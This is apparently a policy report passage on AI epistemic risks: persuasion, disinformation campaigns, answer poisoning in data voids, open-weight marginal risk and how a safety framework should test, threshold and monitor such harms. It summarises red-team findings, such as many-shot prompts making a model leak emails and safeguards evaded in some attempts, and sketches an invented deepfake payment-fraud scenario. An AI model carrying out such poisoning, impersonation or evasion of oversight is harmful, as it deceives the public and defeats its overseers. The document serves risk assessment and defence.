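Small effects could still add up over time, though probably not to much for opinions on a single issue, because the effects fade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that roughly 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If a monthly conversation moves someone by 1 point and 60% of the accumulated effect fades before the next one, the total never exceeds about 1.7 points. Fading may slow after the first month, which would allow a larger total. Accumulation is more plausible for habits, such as no longer checking sources, because people practise them every day.

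Propaganda can also change what people talk about without changing their opinions. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University explain how they measured this in an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). They tracked 11 false stories about Volodymyr Zelensky's supposed extravagance. The stories came from Storm-1516, the Russian network that Linvill suspects of making the Talarico video. One story claimed that Zelensky's wife had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Nobody had previously linked Zelensky to Cartier, so the researchers could count the posts that mentioned them together.

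On average, a story accounted for about 8% of all conversation about Zelensky on X in the week after it appeared. Linvill argues that policymakers may mistake this chatter for public opinion. The researchers chose well-documented stories, which probably spread further than most. A count of posts that mention Cartier may also include some that ridicule the story. Storm-1516 also used social media influencers to spread its stories, so the study doesn't show how much AI contributed.

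Another reply to the sceptics is that investigators miss many operations. Leaked company documents described in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) suggest that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, used generative AI for influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Axios also reports that the US government was cutting back its efforts to expose such campaigns.

The lack of evidence is more reassuring when detection is better. If investigators would notice 70% of operations that swung a national election, finding none has a likelihood ratio of 0.3, which cuts the odds that one happened by 70%. If they would notice only 20%, the ratio is 0.8 and the odds fall by only 20%. Large effects are easier to notice than small ones, so the lack of evidence counts more against an operation that swung an election than against a gradual loss of trust.

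Average effects are also a poor guide to rare crises. Suppose that every year there is a 2% chance that a forged military order starts fighting that kills 100,000 people. That averages 2,000 deaths a year, yet there is an 82% chance that ten years would pass without a case. These numbers are invented, and invented numbers can make any danger look serious, so the argument needs a believable account of how the crisis would happen. Past events offer some material for that account. False suspicions about a video contributed to the attempted coup in Gabon, and a hijacked news account moved American share prices within minutes.

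A crisis may also begin in a data void, a topic with little or no mainstream coverage, where assistants are least reliable. The Global Disinformation Index brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on such topics. Both models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. The researchers chose topics where they expected the models to do poorly, so this isn't an error rate for everyday questions.

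### How 272 experts rated the risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 AI risks over the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated severity only for the risks they knew about.

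The experts rated false or misleading information the fifth most severe risk, with an average of 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 5, close to the highest average of 3.49. They put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe at 12.8% if companies and governments took no further measures, compared with 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society, such as a global collapse of democracy. They estimated that practical, cost-effective measures would lower the chance for false information to between 5% and 10%.

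Each expert also chose the three risks that worried them most. Large-scale disinformation, surveillance and influence came third at 22.1%, behind weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and the concentration of power (23.5%). The loss of a shared reality tied with dangerous capabilities at 21.6%.

Specialists in AI risk thus rate epistemic risks close to dangers that company frameworks already cover, but their probabilities deserve less trust. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. The false information category was also meant to cover only falsehoods that AI spreads inadvertently, yet some experts' comments on it concerned scams and state propaganda. One participant argued that people already absorb so much misinformation from sources such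 as television news that the extra harm to the public "has a ceiling".

The ratings don't clearly separate what AI adds from what would happen anyway. In a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), which announced the study, Vasco Grilo asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered every source of risk instead of only AI. If not, AI may simply have become associated with dangers that already existed.

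### Marginal risk, cheap tools and open models

The third premise is about marginal risk, which is the difference between two quantities:

marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the model − risk if it doesn't

The second quantity includes everything an attacker could use instead, such as photo-editing software, hired actors, troll farms and other AI models.

For a single fake, using AI often makes little difference. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that none of the deceptive election fakes in their collection would have cost more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. Bengio and colleagues list an experiment in which AI-written propaganda changed opinions by 21 points, while real covert propaganda changed them by 23. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Deepfakes, Disinformation, and the Battle for Digital Trust* concludes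 that propaganda still exploits the same psychology, and that AI has mainly made deceptive content faster and cheaper to produce.

Low cost matters much more for long, interactive work. If 2,000 personas each reply to ten people a day for 60 days, they write 1.2 million replies. Hiring people at $5 an hour to write 30 replies an hour would cost $200,000. An AI system that costs a tenth of a cent per reply would cost $1,200. A government could afford either, but a candidate for mayor could probably afford only the AI system. Much of the added harm may therefore come from people who could not have afforded such an operation before.

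According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible, but most evaluations don't systematically compare models with what is already available. It is also unclear how much risk open models pose compared with closed ones, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

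Companies with closed models can make the same argument, since anyone they refuse can download another model. As with the EU's definition of systemic risk, this argument is stronger for a single conversation than for long, complicated work. Bengio and colleagues estimated the lead of the best closed models at less than a year, but even a few months would give banks and election officials some time to prepare.

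Propagandists' choices suggest that closed models offer them something downloaded models don't. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reports that US adversaries have used tools such as ChatGPT and Claude to plan large campaigns, though it wasn't clear whether they were using those tactics against the midterms. These adversaries could instead have used downloaded models, which no company monitors. But they may have chosen closed models only for convenience, and the most automated campaigns reported so far ran on downloaded models.

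A comparison made on release day can also understate the risk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that users may later weaken an open model's safeguards by training it further. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases also accumulate. If ten successive models each raise the risk by 5% over the previous one, no single release looks alarming, but the total risk rises by 63%. Developers can avoid this problem by comparing every model with the same fixed baseline.

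### Free speech and who decides what is true

Developers can measure how persuasive a chatbot is, but they can't yet measure how 2,000 coordinated personas affect a town. Reducing the risk is harder than measuring it because the ability to persuade can also do good. Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss research in which chatbots changed voters' preferences and research in which they durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. A developer that made its model bad at changing minds would lose both effects. Bengio and colleagues warn that efforts to limit manipulation could make AI less useful in education, and that training a model to be truthful can backfire by rewarding deception that is harder to detect.

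The free-speech objection is that people have a right to make political arguments, including bad ones, and to hear them. American law protects many lies too. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes, after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued. These limits on government don't apply to a company's own rules, but when hundreds of millions of people use one company's chatbot, its refusals can also restrict what they are able to say.

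Whoever decides what is true may also get it wrong. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made, but it stopped in May, while investigations into the virus's origin continued. Governments also have their own interests. Biddle (2025) reports in *Pentagon Document* that the United States wanted AI technology for overseas propaganda campaigns, including to "suppress dissenting arguments".

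Rules can avoid much of this problem by targeting cloned voices, invented people and hidden coordination instead of content. The Cairo Review's *The War over Wartime Narratives* also calls for transparency about where narratives come from.

Such rules must still allow anonymity, which protects dissidents and has a long history in politics. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay, for example, argued for the US Constitution under the shared pen name Publius. A rule can let people use pen names while banning swarms that make one operator look like thousands of people.

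Measures that target hidden identity work less well against manipulation by a chatbot that discloses that it is a chatbot. To show that it exaggerated a danger, someone has to judge how great the danger is. Courts make such judgements in fraud cases, and few people call that censorship. But the free-speech objection is much stronger for political persuasion than for scams, because a claim about an investment is usually easier to check than a claim about how immigration will affect a country.

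### Four places to act

Distribution limits most campaigns, so social networks can help counter them, but they can't cover every case. They can see which accounts work together and act on a large scale. Jackson and Hendrix mention that X took down a network of 200,000 accounts. But a social network can't stop a cloned voice on the phone or an agent that befriends a pensioner by email. When Google's and Microsoft's assistants repeated the false claim about Talarico, the companies that supplied the AI were also distributing the falsehood.

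The experts in the Delphi study gave general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies the most responsibility for nearly all the risks. But one participant argued that developers can do little about the loss of a shared reality while building a model, and that whoever offers the model to the public should bear more of the responsibility.

| Position | When it takes effect | Best suited to | Main weakness |
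|---|---|---|---|
| Severe-risk category | Before release | Severe harms that tests can predict | No agreed threshold, and no good test for coordinated campaigns |
| Usage policy | When a customer misuses the model | Known kinds of misuse on a company's own service | Hard to enforce on downloaded models, and the company can change it at will |
| Platform law | When accounts or posts spread | Fake accounts and hidden coordination | Misses phone calls, emails and private chats |
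| Social resilience | Before, during and after an attack | Deception from any source, with or without AI | Slow, with little evidence of what works |

Social resilience is society's ability to resist, absorb and recover from harm, and to adapt afterwards. For epistemic risks it includes media education, quick corrections and legal liability for deception. It is the only one of the four that doesn't depend on finding the attacker or controlling the attacker's tools. The evidence for it so far is not encouraging. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that people recognised from 10.7% to 21.6%, so most still went unrecognised. They also report that people who know a lot about AI are just as easily deceived.

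The evidence of severe harm is very uncertain, but it is enough to justify testing models for severe manipulation. If a model doesn't reach the threshold, a severe-risk category costs the developer little more than the tests. Google's test of Gemini 3 Pro had 610 participants, a minor expense for companies whose leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The present evidence does not, however, justify withholding a model merely because it is good at changing opinions about policy.

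Large-scale fraud by AI agents fits the four premises best. Its victims lose measurable sums, the cost of human labour previously limited its scale, and a rule against it doesn't require anyone to judge political opinions. Hacking to falsify records or hijack a news outlet is also a good candidate for inclusion, and developers already test for most of the skills involved. One-off deepfakes usually add too little to what existing tools can do, and ordinary election posts usually reach too few persuadable people. Usage policies and platform law are better suited to both.

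That division of labour works only if the developer can still monitor how people use the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't close a scammer's account or recall the copies, so it has to test the model's ability to deceive before release.

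## What a framework that covers epistemic risks should contain

No published proposal covers epistemic risks from start to finish, but four have useful parts. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers from a research organisation that tests AI models. It follows the EU's Code of Practice and suggests risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but leaves the tier for manipulation blank. METR doesn't present the template as its own recommendation and doesn't believe it would reduce risks to an acceptable level.

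The other three come from people who work on deployed systems and agents. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sets out the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework for organisations that run agents. The University of California, Berkeley, published a risk-management profile for agentic AI in February 2026, and PPC Land summarises it in *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) explain how their audit firm turns a named risk into a test and a grade.

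### Written threat scenarios

A developer without a written threat scenario can't easily tell what to test or whether a result is worrying. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that sets its thresholds by how much a model would help someone carry out such a scenario. The developer argues that this keeps it from treating harmless capabilities as dangerous. METR's August 2025 template has four sample scenarios for cyberattacks and two for weapons, but none for manipulation.

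Khoo and colleagues define each risk by a part of the system (such as its web access), a type of failure and the resulting harm. They include only three types of failure: the agent performs badly, an outsider tricks it, or one of its tools breaks. These types cover the false tip to the Philadelphia police and a research agent that repeats planted claims. A framework for epistemic risks must also cover deliberate misuse by the agent's owner, as in the case of the 2,000 fake residents.

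There is little direct evidence that writing scenarios prevents harm, and Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated their framework empirically. Scenarios cost little but take a lot of expert time, and they miss whatever the experts fail to imagine. Eticas partly addresses this by listing every known route to a harm and leaving a visible blank where no test exists. If a developer writes "not tested" next to coordinated personas, regulators can at least see where to look.

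### Testing the whole system

According to PPC Land, the Berkeley profile calls on evaluators to test agents working together and to test capabilities in combination, since new dangers can emerge when an agent has several at once. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) calls on developers to test the version that people will use, with its memory settings, standing instructions and access to information. The proposed tests would run over several sessions and vary the pauses between them, the order in which a user reveals personal details, and what happens when the user disagrees. A model could pass every test of a single conversation and still learn, over a month, which worries make a particular user easy to steer.

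There is good evidence that testing a model only in chat can mislead, since Grok 4.20 was far more compliant as an agent than in chat. The evidence on long use is weaker. Li and colleagues describe a four-week experiment in which the assigned type of chatbot and conversation had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. People who used the chatbot more did worse, but they chose how much to use it, so the chatbot may not have been the cause.

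Simulated users make long tests cheaper, but they can distort the results. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative cues more often with simulated users than with real ones. Developers can use simulations to look for problems, but they need human participants to measure effects on people.

Testing every combination is impractical. If memory, voice, video, browsing and web search can each be on or off, one product has 32 versions, and testing each on three subjects in three countries would take 288 studies. A company therefore has to use the scenarios to choose which few to run. Khoo and colleagues offer a method that takes less work, in which a company completes a checklist based on what its agent can do. In their example of a research agent, the checklist narrows 38 possible risks to 10 that the company must address, using 17 controls. But it relies on people judging each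 risk without measuring it.

### A separate measure for each risk

Even manipulation needs separate measures of propensity and efficacy, and the kinds of epistemic risk differ from each other much more. METR's template suggests two evaluations for manipulation, and both concern written text. A fuller set might look like this:

| Risk | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Manipulation | How often the model uses manipulative techniques, and how far beliefs and actions change |
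| Fabrication | How often people accept a fake, compared with how often they accept a genuine recording |
| False consensus | How far a group of personas shifts people's estimate of what their neighbours think |
| Cyber-enabled information attack | Whether an agent can enter a simulated newsroom or public register and change an entry unnoticed |
| Answer poisoning | How often an assistant repeats a planted claim when few reliable pages exist |

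Galdon Clavell and colleagues also set different limits for different routes to the same harm. When a model reveals personal data that a user typed in, they give the highest severity rating if it happens in at least 60% of trials. For data that the model memorised in training, the limit is 30%, because users don't know that this data is exposed. A developer could similarly set a lower limit for hidden persuasion than for persuasion by a declared campaigner.

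Grading a system on its worst result rather than its average is a sound rule for deliberate attacks, because attackers choose the method that works best. In published tests, an old version of GPT-4 revealed email addresses in 0% of trials with a plain prompt, then in 51% and 84% as the prompts contained more examples of a model doing so. The average of 45% would hide both the model's safety with the plain prompt and how badly it failed under pressure.

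Separate measures are expensive, especially when they involve people. They also can't simply be added together, so somebody has to judge which matter most. Outsiders will find it hard to check those judgements if the limits are secret, and Eticas publishes only a few of its limits.

### Thresholds that count many small harms

Grading by the worst result catches severe failures but can miss small losses that happen very often. Khoo and colleagues' method can also miss these losses. A company rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and has to address only risks that reach its minimum on both. In their research-agent example, the minimums are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so the company would not have to address a near-certain harm with an impact of 2 or a catastrophe with a likelihood of 3.

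Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a threshold that uses expected harm instead:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate this with and without AI, take the difference, and add up the differences across all routes of attack. They also multiply the result by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access, lower for access limited to approved customers, and can be higher for open weights. A scheme that takes $500 from each of 200,000 people therefore counts as $100 million, although California's law would probably not treat it as a single catastrophic incident.

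Anterola and colleagues apply the formula to cyberattacks and biological weapons, not manipulation. They describe their cyber figures as illustrative, and found too little evidence to set any number for biological weapons. There is probably too little evidence for political manipulation as well, because nobody has good figures for attempts or successes. The formula is much more useful for fraud, where banks and police record losses. Its danger is false precision, because the product of three guesses can look like a measurement.

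Some harms are also more than the sum of individual losses. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) distinguishes the aggregation of individual harms from collective harm, in which a social or institutional function breaks down. If fake calls with cloned voices lead a town's residents to ignore official flood warnings, the damage is far greater than the annoyance of the calls. A framework could set a separate limit for collective harm, such as a maximum fall in the share of people who act on an official warning in a drill.

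### Safeguards and their side effects

Account monitoring has the best record of the available safeguards. Developers have used it to find and ban influence operations, though nobody knows how many they missed. But it also requires a company to examine private conversations, including some about politics or health. According to PPC Land, the Berkeley profile acknowledges that comprehensive logging can amount to continuous surveillance. The profile therefore asks companies to log only what they need, encrypt the logs and limit how long they keep them.

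Monitoring also leads to false accusations. In 2022 *The New York Times* reported that Google had closed a father's account after its software flagged photographs he had taken of his son for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account. A framework should require human review before a permanent ban, a reason the customer can understand, and an appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision.

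The proposals differ on customer identity checks. METR's template requires them for access to advanced cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, and would send unverified customers' requests to a weaker model. Its sample measures against manipulation include conversation monitoring and a ban on manipulative uses, but no identity checks. Leaving them out is sensible for ordinary chat, because asking for a passport before answering political questions would expose dissidents. The case for checks is stronger when a customer wants to run hundreds of personas or copy a living person's voice. Banks have checked customers for decades, yet criminals still borrow or buy other people's accounts, so it is uncertain how well the checks would work. Like personhood credentials, identity checks also risk excluding people and exposing their data.

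A framework can limit bulk use without requiring anyone to read messages. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026), a critique of the Berkeley profile, recommends capping how often an agent acts, how much it spends and how much it can affect. These caps target the low cost of large-scale deception, but they need customer checks to be effective because an operator can split the work among many accounts. Caps can also obstruct honest bulk users, such as a charity that writes to 50,000 members. No published trial seems to show how much deception they prevent.

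The same critique argues that the profile's checkpoints come too late. If an agent pauses for review only after a set time or number of actions, it may already have made the important decisions. The critique calls instead for human approval before each sensitive action. It is part of its author's case for a rival list of 48 controls. The critique is right about timed checkpoints, but according to PPC Land the profile also requires human approval for any external communication. Such a rule would probably have stopped the false police tip if the reviewer had read the tip.

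People who have to approve hundreds of messages a day will stop reading them, so approval should be required only where a mistake would do real damage. Approval doesn't protect against an owner who wants to deceive, because the owner does the approving. Companies also need a way to stop everything an agent has started. Shutting down one agent doesn't stop others it has already given work to, according to Stanford Law School's critique.

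### Incident reports and outside scrutiny

The Berkeley profile recommends that organisations report incidents to oversight bodies and public databases, and alert the people affected to malfunctions and near misses. Aviation offers some support for this. American pilots have been able to report safety problems confidentially since 1976, and their reports have led to many safety alerts, though nobody knows how many crashes these prevented. Companies will report less if every report could lead to a lawsuit or bad publicity, but full confidentiality would keep victims from learning that someone had deceived them.

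Developers should also send platforms indicators of an attack, such as account names, server addresses and digital fingerprints of fake videos. A shared fingerprint might have helped platforms find the remaining copies of the fake Talarico video. But a mistaken indicator could lock an innocent person out of several services at once, so each platform should check an indicator against its own evidence before acting, and the developer should be able to withdraw it from every platform.

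Outside researchers can find problems that a company has missed or would prefer not to publicise. The security analysis of C2PA by Golaszewski and colleagues led to changes in the standard. Under METR's November 2025 template, developers would give independent evaluators access to their most capable models, including versions with minimal safeguards, and to the models' reasoning. Researchers who study influence operations also need data about real use, which is riskier to share. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a political consultancy obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users that an academic's app had collected. Researchers could instead analyse the data on the developer's computers and take away only aggregate results, though this would make them somewhat less independent.

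### Reasons to reassess

METR's template calls for at least a light test whenever a developer doubles the effective computing power used in training, finishes a round of later training, or gives a model new tools. The most capable models on the market would also get a full assessment every six months, with some exceptions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that recent reasoning models are much better at persuasion than earlier generations, which is a reason to repeat persuasion tests in particular.

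Tracking computing power isn't enough to decide when a model needs reassessing, because Hackenburg and colleagues made a small model about 50% more persuasive without making it larger. Events outside the company should also prompt a new assessment, such as a serious incident or evidence that criminals have found a way around a safeguard. Each reassessment takes money and specialists' time. A study of lasting effects may also take longer than the time between two releases, so companies would have to rely mostly on METR's lighter tests.

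### Who should do what

PPC Land reports that the Berkeley profile gives developers the duty to build defences into the model, vendors to disclose the risks of their products, business buyers to put safeguards in contracts, and users to give clear instructions and read requests for approval. For epistemic risks, platforms and regulators also need duties. METR partly addresses this in its template by asking developers to coordinate with services that could spread manipulation, such as social networks.

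| Element | Model developer | Company deploying the agent | Platform | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Describe what the model makes possible | Describe misuse of its own product | Describe how deception could spread on its service | Publish a minimum set |
| Tests and measures | Test the model with likely tools | Test the finished product | Run drills with known fake accounts | Repeat a sample of tests |
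| Thresholds | Set them before testing | Set stricter ones for sensitive uses | Set rules for restricting accounts | Set the minimum |
| Safeguards | Train refusals and monitor misuse | Check customers, cap bulk use and require approvals | Look for shared control of accounts | Protect privacy and hear appeals |
| Incidents | Report them and share indicators | Tell the developer and the victims | Check indicators, then act | Keep a common record |
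| Outside access | Open models to evaluators | Open the product to evaluators | Provide data under privacy rules | Approve researchers and settle disputes |
| Reassessment | After new training or tools | After new uses or permissions | After an unusual spread of fakes | Order one when needed |

When companies divide duties, each can assume that another has dealt with the problem. Contracts can reduce this risk by naming who must act within a day of a warning. With an open model, the deploying company has to take over the developer's duty to monitor misuse.

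### A worked case: live video and a browser

A company is about to release a system that can appear on video calls with a realistic face and voice and can operate a web browser. All figures below are invented.

In the payment fraud scenario, criminals tell the system to find small firms whose directors appear in online videos. The system learns which clerk handles each firm's payments, poses as the director in a call to that clerk and asks for an urgent transfer of $20,000. Criminals already make about 10,000 similar attempts a year, and 1% succeed.

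The company first tests the parts separately. With the video tool alone, criminals still have to research each firm themselves, so they make no more attempts than before. With the browser alone, they can send only emails, which clerks often ignore. With both, the same budget pays for 100,000 attempts. Testing the video tool alone would have missed this tenfold increase.

Next, 400 office workers agree to take part in an exercise with a "director" played by an actor. The workers accept 180 of 200 genuine calls and 100 of 200 fake ones. Of the 100 who believe a fake, 10 pay without ringing the director back. In other tests, the browser finds a usable target 80% of the time, and bank records suggest that half of such payments can't be stopped or recovered. The chance that an attempt succeeds is therefore:

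0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2%

Before testing, the company set a limit of $12 million a year in added losses.

| | Attempts and success rate | Yearly losses | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 10,000 at 1% | $2 million | – |
| Release without safeguards | 100,000 at 2% | $40 million | $38 million |
| Release with safeguards | 10,000 at 1%, plus 12,000 at 2% | $6.8 million | $4.8 million |

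Without safeguards, the system is far over the limit. The company therefore checks the identity of every customer who wants live video, and requires anyone whose face and voice the system copies to consent in a live session. It caps calls to people whom the customer has never contacted, and adds a hidden watermark that helps investigators trace recorded calls. After a month of trying, a red team gets round these measures in 12% of attempts. If criminals did equally well, 12,000 of their 100,000 attempts would go ahead. The company assumes that the older kind of fraud would continue as well.

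That leaves $4.8 million a year in added losses, or about 240 firms that lose $20,000 each. The estimate is uncertain because only 10 workers in the exercise paid. The true share of deceived clerks who pay could be as high as 18%, which would raise the added losses to about $8.6 million, still under the limit. A named executive accepts this residual risk in writing, and the company sends its reasoning to the regulator. The loss estimate doesn't include the harm to genuine directors whose calls clerks no longer trust.

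The company also limits the risk of a single disaster, such as a deepfake of a finance minister that starts a bank run. Its experts can't estimate the odds of such an event, so the company blocks users from generating the faces and voices of serving officials unless the officials' offices consent. This rule prevents some fraud, but it also blocks some satire.

Monitoring can also harm honest customers. Suppose 100 of 50,000 business customers are criminals, and the detector catches 80 of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest ones. It would flag about 250 honest customers, about three times the number of criminals it catches. The company therefore pauses a flagged customer's calls to strangers for up to a day while a person reviews the account, and doesn't ban anyone based on the detector alone.

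If the estimate is right, there will be about 20 successful frauds a month, and banks and police will trace roughly four of them to the system. If losses reach the $12 million limit, they will trace about ten. The company commits to reopening its decision if it learns of eight or more traced cases in one month. That would happen in about 5% of months if the estimate is right, and in about 78% if losses had reached the limit. Once the decision is reopened, the system may call only people who have agreed to receive its calls until the new assessment is finished. The company should also investigate any month with no traced cases, because that would happen less than 2% of the time if the estimate is right and the banks are still reporting.
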